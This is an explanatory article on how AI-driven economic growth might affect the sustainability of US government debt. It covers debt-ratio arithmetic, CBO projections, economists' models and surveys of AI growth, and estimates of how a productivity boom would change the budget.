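# How transformative AI growth would change the sustainability of government debt

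## What makes government debt sustainable?

Government debt is the money a government has borrowed and not yet repaid. It grows in any year when the government spends more than it collects. Governments rarely pay it off, and usually sell new bonds to repay old ones as they fall due. Economists therefore compare the debt with the economy that supports it. The usual measure is the debt ratio, which is the debt divided by one year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in that year. In the United States, Japan, France and Italy, the ratio is near or above 100 percent.

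The debt-to-GDP ratio can fall because the government borrows less or because the economy grows faster. Politicians find growth more attractive because it doesn't require raising tax rates or cutting benefits, and artificial intelligence has given this approach new supporters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opened a 2026 meeting of the Group of 20 large economies by saying that the world is awash in debt and that growth is the only way out. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, quotes him as saying in September, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this."

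Elon Musk went further in 2025, calling large-scale AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the US debt crisis, according to Pringle (2026) in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*. Stan (2026) reports in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* that he repeated the claim in October 2026, after running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had persuaded him that the government could not solve the problem by cutting spending. Musk gave no growth rate. The same arithmetic applies to Bessent's 3 percent, which would be a good year by recent American standards, and to the transformative growth that some technologists expect from AI, meaning a rise in GDP of roughly 10 percent a year or more.

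### The arithmetic of the debt ratio

Three quantities besides the debt itself determine where the ratio goes.

- The primary balance is government revenue minus all spending except interest. A negative figure is a primary deficit.
- The interest rate, r, is the average real (inflation-adjusted) rate that the government pays on its debt.
- The growth rate, g, is the real growth rate of GDP.

Suppose a government starts the year owing an amount D, in a country whose GDP last year was Y. Over the year it owes interest of r × D, and it borrows to cover both that interest and its primary deficit, P. It ends the year owing (1 + r) × D + P. Meanwhile GDP has grown to (1 + g) × Y. Dividing the new debt by the new GDP gives the law of motion for the ratio:

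next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit as a share of GDP

Inflation does not appear in the equation because it raises nominal GDP growth and the nominal interest rate together, so its effects cancel. The growth and interest rates must either both be real or both be nominal.

Subtracting this year's ratio from both sides shows what makes it move:

change in the ratio = this year's ratio × (r − g) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

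The term r − g is the interest-growth gap. When it is positive, old debt grows faster than the economy, and when it is negative, old debt shrinks relative to the economy even if the government never repays any of it. The debt ratio holds steady when the primary balance equals the ratio multiplied by (r − g) / (1 + g), or roughly the ratio times the gap. A country with debt of 100 percent of GDP and r one point above g needs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP to keep its ratio steady. If r is one point below g, it can run a primary deficit of about 1 percent of GDP forever without raising the ratio.

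Suppose a country owes 100 percent of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP every year. If r equals g, the old debt stays constant relative to GDP, and each year's deficit adds 2.5 points to the debt ratio. After 30 years the ratio is 100 + 30 × 2.5 = 175 percent. The table shows the same calculation with growth of 2 percent and an interest rate of 1 or 3 percent.

| Interest rate and growth | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 30 years | Where the ratio ends up |
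|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1%, g = 2% | 115% | 140% | levels off near 255% |
| r = 2%, g = 2% | 125% | 175% | rises by 2.5 points a year without end |
| r = 3%, g = 2% | 136% | 221% | rises ever faster |

A favorable gap does not by itself stop the debt ratio from rising. In the first row, the government could run a primary deficit of about 1 percent of GDP without raising the ratio, but it runs one of 2.5 percent. The ratio therefore rises until the debt is so large that the gap lowers the ratio by 2.5 points a year, enough to offset the deficit. That happens at 255 percent of GDP, a higher level than most governments would want. In the last row, the ratio never levels off, because interest on the added debt itself adds to the debt.

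The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate also matters more when the debt is larger. When debt is 100 percent of GDP, one extra point of growth lowers the debt-to-GDP ratio by about one point a year, compared with about half a point when debt is 50 percent of GDP. The most indebted countries would therefore gain the most from a boom and lose the most from a rise in interest rates.

### What "sustainable" means

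People often use different tests of whether a debt is sustainable. The simplest is whether the ratio of debt to GDP is stable. This test ignores the level, since a ratio can be stable at 50 percent or at 200 percent. *The US budget math is looking dangerous*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds no credible argument that any particular level is unsustainable in itself, and cites Japan, which has had a very high ratio for a long time. The level still matters in one respect, because a larger debt costs more to service at any given interest rate.

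Public finance theorists prefer a test based on present value. Applying the law of motion repeatedly shows that today's debt equals the discounted value of all future primary surpluses plus the discounted value of whatever debt remains at the end. If that last term approaches zero, future surpluses fully cover the debt. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and r one point above g, a permanent primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP would be enough. However, the test does not restrict timing, so a government can run deficits for decades and still pass if it promises large enough surpluses afterwards. The test also stops working when r is below g, because a surplus of a given share of GDP then has a larger present value the later it occurs, and the sum has no finite value.

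A finance ministry's main concern is whether investors will keep buying new bonds as old ones fall due. By that test, warnings about US debt have long looked wrong. SIEPR notes that the US government borrows in the largest and most liquid sovereign debt market in history, and that for decades its interest rates drifted down while its debt drifted up. But investors' willingness to buy depends on where they expect the debt ratio to go, and if they have doubts they demand a higher interest rate, r, which raises the ratio further. SIEPR cites a rule of thumb that each added point on the debt ratio raises the government's interest rate by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points. Ma reports that Phillip Swagel, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official US budget projections, puts the figure at 0.015. The effect of one year's borrowing is tiny, but at Swagel's estimate a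 75-point rise in the ratio would add about 1.1 percentage points to the interest rate, enough to move a country from the middle row of the table to the bottom one.

The economist Olivier Blanchard, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, offers a definition that combines these tests: "debt is sustainable if the probability of a debt explosion is small." He admits that someone still has to decide what counts as an explosion and how small the probability must be. Because the definition is based on probability, it suits a question about AI, where nobody knows the future growth rate and a government could easily pass the test in one scenario and fail it in another. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whom SIEPR also quotes, define an explosive path more concretely, as one where interest costs are so high that stabilizing the ratio would take lasting surpluses of a size that governments have seldom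 managed.

### Blanchard's case for relaxing, and what has happened since

Blanchard is also the best-known source of the argument that high debt need not be alarming. His book *Fiscal Policy under Low Interest Rates* started from the fact that r had been below g for years. Under that condition, existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, so a government can run a moderate primary deficit every year without its debt ratio rising indefinitely. The condition did not look like a fluke. Research that SIEPR cites finds that r has generally been below g over the long historical record, and real interest rates had been falling across the advanced economies for decades. Economists dispute the reasons, but the candidates include aging populations, a worldwide glut of savings and growing demand for safe assets, none of which seemed likely to disappear quickly.

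SIEPR extended Blanchard's chart from 2021, where his data ended, to 2025. By then the real interest rate had climbed steeply and roughly equaled the growth rate. This moved the United States from the top row of the table to the middle one, so it could no longer run a primary deficit without raising the debt ratio. SIEPR cautions that r could fall as quickly as it rose.

How soon a change in interest rates reaches the budget depends on how fast old bonds mature. At the end of August 2026 the average interest rate on outstanding marketable US debt was 3.48 percent, while the yield on a ten-year Treasury bond was close to 5.35 percent in early October, according to 李, in *贝森特重弹“降债”老调，市场人士：愿景不是计划*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. As the Treasury replaces old bonds with new ones at higher rates, the average will keep rising even if market yields do not. Auerbach and Gale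 (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, point out that in CBO's 2026 projections the average interest rate on federal debt overtakes the growth rate in 2031, rather than in 2046 as projected a year earlier, and exceeds it by 0.63 percentage points by 2056.

Blanchard's reasoning still holds, but it depends on interest rates staying below the growth rate, and that condition is weakening in the United States. A lasting rise in growth could restore it if interest rates did not rise as well.

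### Where the United States stands

US government debt is measured in two ways. Gross debt, the larger figure, was about $40 trillion in autumn 2026. It includes bonds held in the government's own accounts, chiefly the trust funds of Social Security (the public pension system) and similar programs. Debt held by the public counts only what the government owes to outside investors, foreign governments and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. CBO's estimates for the end of the 2026 fiscal year, as given in Fox Business' *US debt set to crush World War II record*, are $39.4 trillion for gross debt (roughly 124 percent of GDP) and $32 trillion for debt held by the public (roughly 101 percent).

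Debt held by the public, the smaller figure, is the better guide to sustainability because the government pays the interest on the trust funds' bonds to itself and never has to sell those bonds in the market. Below, "debt ratio" refers to debt held by the public unless gross debt is specified.

In its February 2026 outlook, CBO projected that the ratio would rise from 101 percent in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, passing the record of 106 percent set in 1946. Its long-term projections show the ratio reaching 175 percent in 2056. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* puts the ratio at 129 percent in 2040, so it would rise by about 2 percentage points a year until then and by nearly 3 a year afterwards.

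CBO's projection ends at the same debt ratio as the worked example, but with smaller primary deficits and a worsening gap between r and g. The primary deficit falls from 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to 1.9 percent in 2031, then rises to 2.2 percent in 2056. Thirty years of primary deficits averaging about 2.1 percent would add about 63 points to the ratio if r equaled g throughout, so they account for most of the 74-point rise and interest for the rest. A test by Auerbach and Gale supports this. They held the government's average interest rate at its projected 2027 level, and the ratio still reached 152 percent in 2056. They calculate that bringing the ratio back to 99 percent in that year would require permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP from 2027 on, which equals a 27 percent increase in income tax revenue.

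These baseline projections assume that current law stays in force, including the scheduled end of some tax cuts. Auerbach and Gale think Congress is more likely to extend the cuts and maintain government services, which would raise the ratio to 211 percent in 2056. CBO also completed its projections before the Supreme Court struck down many of the 2025 tariffs. Losing half of the projected tariff revenue would add 16 percentage points to the ratio by 2056.

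Interest rates have also risen above the baseline. CBO assumed an average ten-year Treasury yield of 4.1 percent for 2026, and the yield was 5.2 percent on September 24, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). That document is a press release from the committee's Democrats, but its numbers come from a CBO letter. CBO estimates that the ratio would reach 222 percent in 2056 if rates rose gradually to one percentage point above the baseline.

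The news has been better only on growth. Swagel said in October 2026 that CBO had detected a pickup in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital). He said its next forecast, due in early 2027, would show stronger growth and include its views on AI, but that the extra growth would not be enough.

### How much growth would hold the ratio steady?

The debt equation can also be solved for the growth rate that would hold the debt-to-GDP ratio constant. When debt is near 100 percent of GDP, that rate is roughly the interest rate plus the primary deficit as a share of GDP. Rebecca Patterson, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, used a real interest rate of 1.4 percent and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent to calculate that the economy would have to grow 4 percent a year for a decade, about twice its current pace.

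Ma also reports estimates of 3.5 to 4 percent from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and 5 to 6 percent from Swagel, who warned that he was doing arithmetic on the fly. Patterson's and Swagel's estimates differ mostly because they use different values of r. Patterson's 1.4 percent is close to what the government pays on its existing debt after inflation. Swagel assumed nominal rates of 4 to 5 percent, which are closer to the rates on new borrowing, so he needed nominal growth of 7 to 8 percent to keep growth three points above the interest rate.

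Bessent's 3 percent is at the bottom of the range, though it has some support. *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?* (Steil and Schuster 2026) finds that the debt-to-GDP ratio roughly stabilizes if the economy grows at that rate. At Patterson's interest rate, this would require the primary deficit to shrink to about 1.6 percent of GDP, a full percentage point below its present size. Faster growth would provide part of that reduction by raising tax revenue, as long as Congress did not spend it. Even then, the ratio would only level off at about today's record level rather than fall.

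Recent history is also discouraging. Steil and Schuster count only five calendar years since 2000 in which US growth reached 3 percent. Growth came close in 2023 and 2024, but the deficit exceeded 6 percent of GDP in both years. Bessent has since added a condition, speaking on October 5 of both growth above 3 percent and spending restraint.

AI could change this arithmetic in three ways. It could raise g, the effect Bessent and Musk have in mind. It could also raise r, since a strong economy tends to push interest rates up, and a boom that added one point to both would leave the gap between them unchanged. Finally, it could change the primary balance. Tax receipts depend on who earns the new income as well as how much of it there is, and some spending grows with the economy. Social Security benefits, for example, follow wages, as Swagel pointed out. At today's debt ratio, a boom that widened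 the primary deficit by 1 percent of GDP would cancel the benefit of about one point of extra growth.

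## How much faster could AI make economies grow?

Economists' lowest estimates of what AI will add to growth are below a tenth of a percentage point a year, while some growth models allow for economies that double every few years. Three scenarios cover most of this range.

- A modest AI gain adds up to about 0.3 percentage points a year to GDP growth. AI makes some existing work cheaper, and the rest of the economy carries on much as before.
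- An AI productivity boom adds about 0.5 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or more. Businesses in most industries would have to reorganize their work around AI.
- Transformative growth means that GDP grows by roughly 10 percent a year or more. Machines would have to take over nearly all work, probably including scientific research.

In its 2026 outlook, CBO projects that the US economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. The table shows what each scenario would add.

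| Scenario | GDP growth a year | GDP after ten years, compared with CBO's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI gain | up to 2.1% | up to 3% higher |
| AI productivity boom | 2.3% to 3.3% | 5% to 16% higher |
| Transformative growth | 10% or more | more than twice as high |

CBO's baseline already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This is partly why the agency raised its growth forecast from the 1.6 percent it projected a year earlier.

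### Adding up cheaper tasks

The lowest estimates come from adding up savings on individual tasks. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises economy-wide productivity by the share of tasks affected multiplied by their average cost saving.

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of all tasks, measured by their economic value. He assumes that within ten years firms will find AI profitable for about 23 percent of these tasks, or 4.6 percent of the total. In experiments with early chatbots, AI cut the labor cost of a task by about 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade,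 or 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points a year.

Other forecasters get larger figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a paper from the German development bank KfW, lists estimates of 0.3 points a year from both the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Goldman Sachs, though Goldman expects no effect before 2027. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

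Acemoglu's formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how widely firms would have to use AI for each forecast to come true. The comparison is rough because some forecasts are for TFP and others for GDP, and not all the forecasters used his method.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Share of exposed tasks on which firms would use AI, if it cuts costs by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 to 0.07 points | 23% |
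| CBO | 0.1 points | about a third |
| Penn Wharton | about 0.15 points | about half |
| Dallas Fed, Goldman Sachs | 0.3 points | all |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | all, and AI would have to cut costs by about 35% |

Acemoglu's own estimates of what AI can do are therefore consistent with the whole range of modest gains, and the size of the gain depends only on how many firms find AI worth using. A boom requires larger savings on each task, or AI that can do more tasks. Both are plausible, since the experiments behind the 27 percent figure used much weaker systems than today's.

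*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how sensitive the formula is to its inputs. It keeps the estimate that 19.9 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, but assumes that AI is profitable on all of them. It also replaces the 27 percent saving with a projected productivity increase of 175 percent, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. The resulting 20 percent gain over ten years is too high, because a productivity increase is not the same as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time per task. With that saving, the formula gives about 7 percent over the decade, which would still be a boom.

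AI companies' spending also points to a boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter's calculation of how productive AI would have to become for the industry's planned investment to pay off. In their moderate case, the AI sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of the economy and US GDP is about 5 percentage points higher by 2030. But the calculation reflects the companies' expectations, and they may be building too much.

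### How growth could reach 10 percent a year

Making tasks cheaper would not produce transformative growth on its own, because each saving happens only once. In the models where growth reaches 10 percent a year, the role of machines in the economy changes.

Today, machines need people to work with them. A company that buys a second computer for each employee gains much less than it did from the first, so an economy cannot keep growing quickly just by adding equipment. If machines could do the employees' work as well, this limit would disappear. The economy could invest part of its output in new machines, which would produce more output, part of which would pay for still more machines. Its growth rate would then be:

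growth = share of output invested ÷ (value of capital ÷ annual output) − depreciation rate

Jones and Tonetti assume that today's economy invests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. With those values, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3 percent a year. If machines became so cheap and productive that the economy needed capital worth only one year of output, it would grow by 15 percent a year. Full automation leads to transformative growth only if machines also improve a great deal or the economy invests much more.

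Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once people are no longer needed for production, growth could approach the pace at which the world accumulates computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy and other hardware don't run short. The forecasts they cite for when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work range from 2027 to 2047.

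AI could also speed up research. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. If AI can do research, a richer economy can pay for more of it without waiting for a larger population. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, growth could become explosive, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

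Economists disagree about whether automating production or automating research matters more for growth. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models (2023, revised 2026), found that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would make the change faster but might not cause it alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give research a larger role. In their model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation of an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output became infinite within six years.

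No real economy can produce infinite output, so the simulation shows only that growth would accelerate until it reached some limit that the model leaves out. The speed of growth also depends on how well AI research scales. According to Windfall Trust, Trammell has argued that many AI researchers working in parallel may not make discoveries proportionally faster.

### Why slow tasks could hold growth back

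The main objection to these models is that production depends on many tasks, and the slowest ones limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slowest tasks weak links. Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Jones, cited in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones points out that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years.

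Suppose a hospital needs one hour of diagnosis and two hours of nursing to treat each patient, and AI makes diagnosis instant and free. With the same number of nurses, the hospital can't treat more patients. If its doctors retrain as nurses, each patient takes two hours of staff time rather than three, and the hospital can treat 50 percent more patients, which is the most it can gain from better diagnosis.

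In most of the economy, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is zero in the hospital, where the recipe is fixed. At one or above, unlimited amounts of a single task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP:

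new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise output by just under 20 percent. These estimates depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between automated work and the rest of the economy. Automating cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple output if σ were 0.75.

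These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as in the hospital example before the doctors retrain. If every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks and was just as productive there, the gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth, far more than a productivity boom would. But the extra growth would stop once the workers had moved, unless machines took over more tasks.

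Jones and Tonetti also simulated economies in which automation keeps spreading and speeds up research. If machines continue to improve at the rate seen across US private business since 1950, growth in the simulation rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If people had to do 5 percent of tasks forever, unlimited productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6, after which growth would slow to the rate at which people themselves improve.

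The paper calls its numbers preliminary. Its estimate of past automation is also unusual because it relies on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the unautomated tasks that hold back growth. Optimists reply that the weak links will not last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia argue that bottlenecks could attract automation, because as more people work on the remaining tasks, they produce the data that AI needs to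 learn them.

Weak links delay transformative growth but don't rule it out, unless some essential tasks can never be automated. The length of the delay matters a great deal for public debt. CBO's projections end in 2056, and growth reaches 10 percent a year well before then in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations and long after in the other.

### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed experts about AI and the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

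The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. With slow progress, AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it could handle almost all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, it would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

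The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2045–2049, all outcomes considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth similar to that of the decades after the Second World War. The most common reason economists gave for not expecting faster growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips.

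The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Under rapid progress, the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, and some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes such gaps largely to whether forecasters expect AI to match people in all areas. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This fits the dispute over weak links, in which both sides can agree about the technology and still expect very different growth.

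Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey made it into the final sample, although the researchers adjusted the economists' answers for differences in experience and region. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has since used the survey to model the effect of AI on federal debt, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. In its scenario, an AI boom raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade. The survey's headline forecast is also 2.5 percent, but that figure is for GDP growth and is close to the recent average. For TFP, the economists' median forecast was only 1.2 percent a year in the late 2020s and 1.5 percent in the late 2040s.

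### What the productivity data show so far

US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 2.3 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to Bales, compared with an average of about 1.4 percent before generative AI. This would count as a boom if it lasts, and CBO's director has also reported a pickup in total factor productivity. But Bales says it is unclear how much of the change comes from AI and how much from the business cycle. Only about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, so its direct effect on the whole economy was probably still small.

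Software development is further along, and there the gains shrink between individual tasks and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study the MIT Sloan School of Management described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. This roughly fits the weak-link argument. If coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before, a 180 percent increase in coding speed would raise releases by about 30 percent.

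Measured productivity can fall at first when companies adopt AI. Suppose a company takes 5 of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign its operations around AI. Its output drops by about 5 percent while its payroll stays the same. The new way of working is a valuable investment, but much of its value doesn't appear in the statistics until the company produces more. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

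Earlier technologies took decades to show their full effect. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Bales notes that steam power added less than 0.01 percent a year to British productivity growth before 1800, and 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year between 1830 and 1850. Electricity did little for American factories until the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in assembly lines. US productivity growth was slow from 1973 to 1995, despite heavy investment in information technology, then roughly doubled in the late 1990s as the internet and business software spread. The Dallas Fed argues that such booms often appear only about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses have fully adopted the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would be the early 2040s.

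AI could spread faster than technologies that needed a new power source or network, because most businesses already have the computers, internet connections and digital records it uses. A developer can also deliver a better model to all its customers at once. Redesigning jobs and training staff will still take time, especially for work done away from a screen.

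## How much would an AI productivity boom lower the debt ratio?

If AI raised annual US productivity growth by half a percentage point for the next 30 years, the debt ratio would still rise, but to about 136 percent in 2056 rather than 175 percent. This estimate comes from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which builds on CBO's projections and assumes that Congress leaves tax law and benefit rules as they are.

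### From faster productivity to lower debt

In 2025 CBO published an analysis of how faster productivity growth would change GDP, interest rates, revenue and each type of spending. Dynan and colleagues apply those changes to CBO's 2026 projections. If the earlier analysis showed a program's share of GDP falling by, say, 3 percent after 20 years, they reduce its projected share in 2046 by 3 percent.

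The first scenario in Elmendorf, Hubbard and Liscow's *Policies to Reduce Federal Budget Deficits by Increasing Economic Growth* (2025) raises TFP growth among private businesses outside farming from 1.1 to 1.6 percent a year, on top of the small AI effect already in CBO's baseline. These businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so the direct effect on GDP growth is only 0.38 percentage points. Most of the remaining increase in GDP growth comes from investment. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Liscow explain that in CBO's model, higher productivity raises wages, which draws more people into work. Capital then earns a better return, so companies invest more.

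GDP is 5 percent higher than in the baseline after ten years, 10 percent higher after 20 and 16 percent higher after 30. That is about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, the lower end of an AI productivity boom. Unlike the other scenarios, this one assumes that all incomes rise in proportion.

### Where the 39 points come from

Faster growth changes the debt ratio through four channels.

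- Tax revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets.
- Noninterest spending rises more slowly than GDP.
- Existing debt becomes smaller relative to the larger economy.
- Interest rates rise, so the government pays more on new borrowing and on old debt as it refinances it.

The table shows how much each contributes, with the last two channels combined.

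| Source of the change | Effect on the debt ratio in 2056 |
|---|---|
| Noninterest spending falls relative to GDP | −30 points |
| Higher GDP and higher interest rates change the weight of existing debt | −7 points |
| Revenue rises relative to GDP | −2 points |
| Total | −39 points |

Revenue contributes little to the improvement, though politicians usually present extra tax receipts as the main benefit of growth. *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (Riedl 2026) estimates that one extra point of productivity growth would bring in another $834 billion a year by 2036. But GDP would grow almost as fast as revenue, so revenue would hardly change as a share of GDP. CBO estimates that 30 years of the half-point boom would raise that share by only 0.14 percentage points. The budget improves because revenue keeps pace with GDP while spending grows more slowly.

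Social Security is the clearest case of spending that falls behind. A new retiree's first benefit depends on wages, but after that the benefit rises only with prices. Suppose a worker retires in 2036, when the boom has made wages 5 percent higher than they would have been. Her benefit stays about 5 percent higher throughout her retirement. By 2056 wages are 16 percent higher, but only people who retire around then receive the full gain.

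Social Security spending rises gradually in response to higher GDP, as retirees with higher starting benefits replace those with lower ones. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that a 1 percent increase in GDP raises Social Security spending by 0.25 percent over the first ten years, but by 0.81 percent after 30 years. If GDP were 16 percent higher, Social Security spending would be about 13 percent higher after 30 years.

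Health spending also responds to growth with a delay. CBO assumes that faster growth affects spending per person in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, only after the first ten years. It makes similar assumptions for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Growth also lifts some people above Medicaid's income limits.

Discretionary spending covers defense, research, transportation and other programs whose budgets Congress sets each year. Dynan and colleagues assume this spending rises with inflation for ten years and then, after a five-year transition, in line with GDP. Growth in the first decade therefore permanently reduces its share of GDP. In their scenario, the share falls from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056.

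Higher interest rates would offset part of the gain. CBO expects rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth, mainly because companies would want to borrow more to invest. If rates didn't change, the boom would lower the debt ratio by 51 points instead of 39, leaving it at about 124 percent. Higher rates thus cancel a little under a quarter of the potential reduction, close to Riedl's estimate for 2036. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects a larger offset. According to Fortune (2026), he calculates that higher interest costs would cancel about $750 billion of the $1.5 trillion improvement implied by the White House's growth forecast.

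### Why CBO's 2025 scenario looked better

CBO's own estimate for this boom was more reassuring. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, which CBO published in May 2025, started from a baseline in which debt reached 156 percent of GDP in 2055. With total factor productivity growth half a percentage point higher, the ratio leveled off near 113 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?*. The investment firm Apollo suggested that AI could solve the US fiscal problem, although CBO had not attributed the faster growth to AI alone.

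The newer study's ratio of 136 percent is 23 points higher, but the benefit of the boom has barely changed. The table compares the study with three editions of CBO's scenario. The 2023 figures come from CBO and the 2024 figures from American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*.

| Projection | Final year | Baseline debt ratio | Ratio with TFP growth 0.5 points higher | Gain |
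|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2023 | 2053 | 181% | 137% | 44 points |
| CBO, 2024 | 2054 | 166% | 124% | 42 points |
| CBO, 2025 | 2055 | 156% | 113% | 43 points |
| Dynan and colleagues, 2026 | 2056 | 175% | 136% | 39 points |

Most of the 23-point difference comes from the baseline. CBO now projects a ratio of 172 percent in 2055, 16 points higher than it projected a year earlier, and extending the projection to 2056 adds 3 more. The remaining 4 points reflect the smaller gain from the boom.

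That gain is smaller because the two studies treat discretionary spending differently. CBO's scenario assumed that Congress would never spend more on these programs in response to faster growth. Applied to the 2026 baseline, that assumption would reduce discretionary spending to 4.0 percent of GDP in 2056, compared with 4.5 percent in the newer study. The difference grows gradually from the late 2030s and adds roughly 5 points to the newer study's debt ratio by 2056.

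The baseline projection of the debt ratio has changed by as much as 25 percentage points between editions, more than half the reduction the boom would bring. In 2025, Elmendorf and colleagues concluded that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth for 30 years would stabilize the debt ratio. Under the baseline a year later, the same boom would leave the ratio rising.

### Would spending really fall behind?

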